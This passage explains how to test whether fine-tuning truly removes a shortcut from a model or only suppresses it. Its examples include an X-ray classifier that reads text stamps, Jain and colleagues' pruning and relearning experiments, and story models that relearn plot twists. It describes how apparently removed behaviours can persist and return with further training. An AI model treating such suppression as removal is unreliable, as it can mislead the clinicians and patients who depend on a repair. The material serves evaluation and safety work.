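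The fine-tuning data didn't contradict the cue either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report that the text in their 200 images still helped to predict the diagnosis, so training didn't discourage the head from using it. The result fits the earlier finding that a shortcut can survive when the data never penalise it, but it doesn't show what balanced data would do. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest comparing these data with images with the text removed. The experiments on cue-free data showed that the comparison would also need a balanced set, in which the text is present but doesn't help to predict the diagnosis.

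Muhumuza and Kalenzi also switched off the head in an X-ray classifier that someone else had fine-tuned. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three suspicious heads, it changed for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and a second classifier gave a similar result for the single head. They infer that other parts of the network carry the same information, so removing a few heads has no specific effect. But the classifiers would also behave this way if they didn't use the text at all.

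The cue test could distinguish these explanations. If other parts of the network carry the information, removing the text from the image should change diagnoses even though switching off the heads doesn't. The researchers made the edited images, but they report only the effect on attention, not on diagnoses.

### Measuring how fast the shortcut returns

If a repair has removed a shortcut completely, the model shouldn't relearn it faster than a similar model that never had it. To test this, the clinic would train copies of both on the same biased films, with the same settings, and repeat the cue test every few steps. If the repaired model follows the stamp again after 20 steps and the comparison model takes 200, the repaired model probably kept something that helps it relearn the shortcut. The clinic should repeat the experiment several times with the films in different orders.

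Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used this approach along with probing and pruning, which removes neurons from a network. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They pretrained a model with about 3 million parameters to do simple tasks on strings of letters. In the version that matters most here, its counting tasks were almost always about the letter *a*.
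2. They fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some of the training sets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count each *a* and add one.
3. They tested whether it could still count *a*.

When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's apparently lost ability to count *a*s, and accuracy at counting *b*s fell. The pruned neurons were those whose removal would most improve the counting of *a*s. A linear probe could also usually still read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

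Jain and colleagues call the small change that fine-tuning added a wrapper. If *f*(*x*) is the number of *a*s in a string, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* adds one. For a string with six *a*s and seven *b*s, *f* gives 6 and the wrapper turns it into 7. Pruning removes the wrapper, and the model outputs 6 again.

The relearning test gave a less dramatic result. The fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 training steps to count *a* perfectly again. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. When pretraining had included more examples of counting *b*, the fine-tuned model could count *a* again within 100 to 1,000 steps.

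This experiment was likely to preserve the old ability because counting *a* remained useful during fine-tuning, whereas balanced data would penalise a shortcut. The learning rates were also 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. In another set of models, built by translating a program directly into weights, a larger learning rate and data without the correlation did shift attention away from *a*. Lubana and colleagues also found that a large learning rate can change a model's mechanism.

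It's also unclear how closely a wrapper around letter counting resembles a shortcut in a large model. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single block of layers accounted for all the harm in their image networks, so pruning a few neurons may not reveal every suppressed shortcut.

Jain and colleagues tested removal more directly with small language models that wrote children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them on twists again. They compared these with a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, for two methods at the larger of two learning rates.

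| Model | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with added randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Simply leaving out twists didn't stop the model from writing them, much as cue-free data often fail to remove a shortcut. With randomisation, the model started at the same level as the comparison model but relearned faster. But almost all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from about 16 stories, so the difference between 56% and 31% would be only four stories. The training losses are stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned models' losses fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

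A model can relearn a shortcut quickly even if the repair removed it, because the model may still detect the stamp. Suppose the stamp's effect on the diagnosis is *u* × *v*, where *u* is how strongly the model detects the stamp and *v* is how strongly it uses it. A repair reduces *v* to 0 but leaves *u* at 1. A model that has rarely seen stamps has a *u* of 0.1 and a *v* of 0. The change in *v* in the first training step is proportional to *u*, so the change in the stamp's effect is proportional to *u*². The repaired model therefore initially relearns the shortcut 100 times as fast as the model that has rarely seen stamps. A better comparison is a model that detects stamps equally well but has never used them for diagnosis, for example because stamps appeared at random in its training films.

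### When suppression is enough

Suppression may be enough if the clinic keeps the model's weights fixed and uses it only on films like those it tested. The clinic can then rely on tests of how often the stamp still changes a diagnosis, and doesn't need to prove that no trace of the shortcut remains. Whether a failure rate below 1% is acceptable depends on the number of patients and the harm of each error. With 50,000 films a year, up to 500 diagnoses could still depend on the stamp.

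The clinic also has to notice if its films change. Yang and colleagues recommend that a deployed model's performance be monitored continuously, overall and for each patient group. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models, so a clinic shouldn't assume that someone has tested a model on patients like its own. The clinic can keep a set of paired films with and without the stamp and rerun the cue test whenever it changes a scanner or updates the model.

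Suppression is less reassuring if other people will train the model further. A hospital that fine-tunes it on its own stamped films could quickly bring the shortcut back, and Jain and colleagues warn that even training on an apparently unrelated task can undo a behavioural repair. A developer who releases the weights should therefore run the relearning test, and should publish the cue test so that users can repeat it after fine-tuning. The standard should also be higher if someone might exploit the shortcut deliberately, because a 1% failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection against a person who can search for inputs on which the model fails.

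Removing a shortcut completely isn't always the right goal either. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, so a model's reliance on it should match its real effect. They also found that among models identifying films without disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. For features like sex, the developer has to decide how much reliance is justified before testing whether the repair has achieved it.
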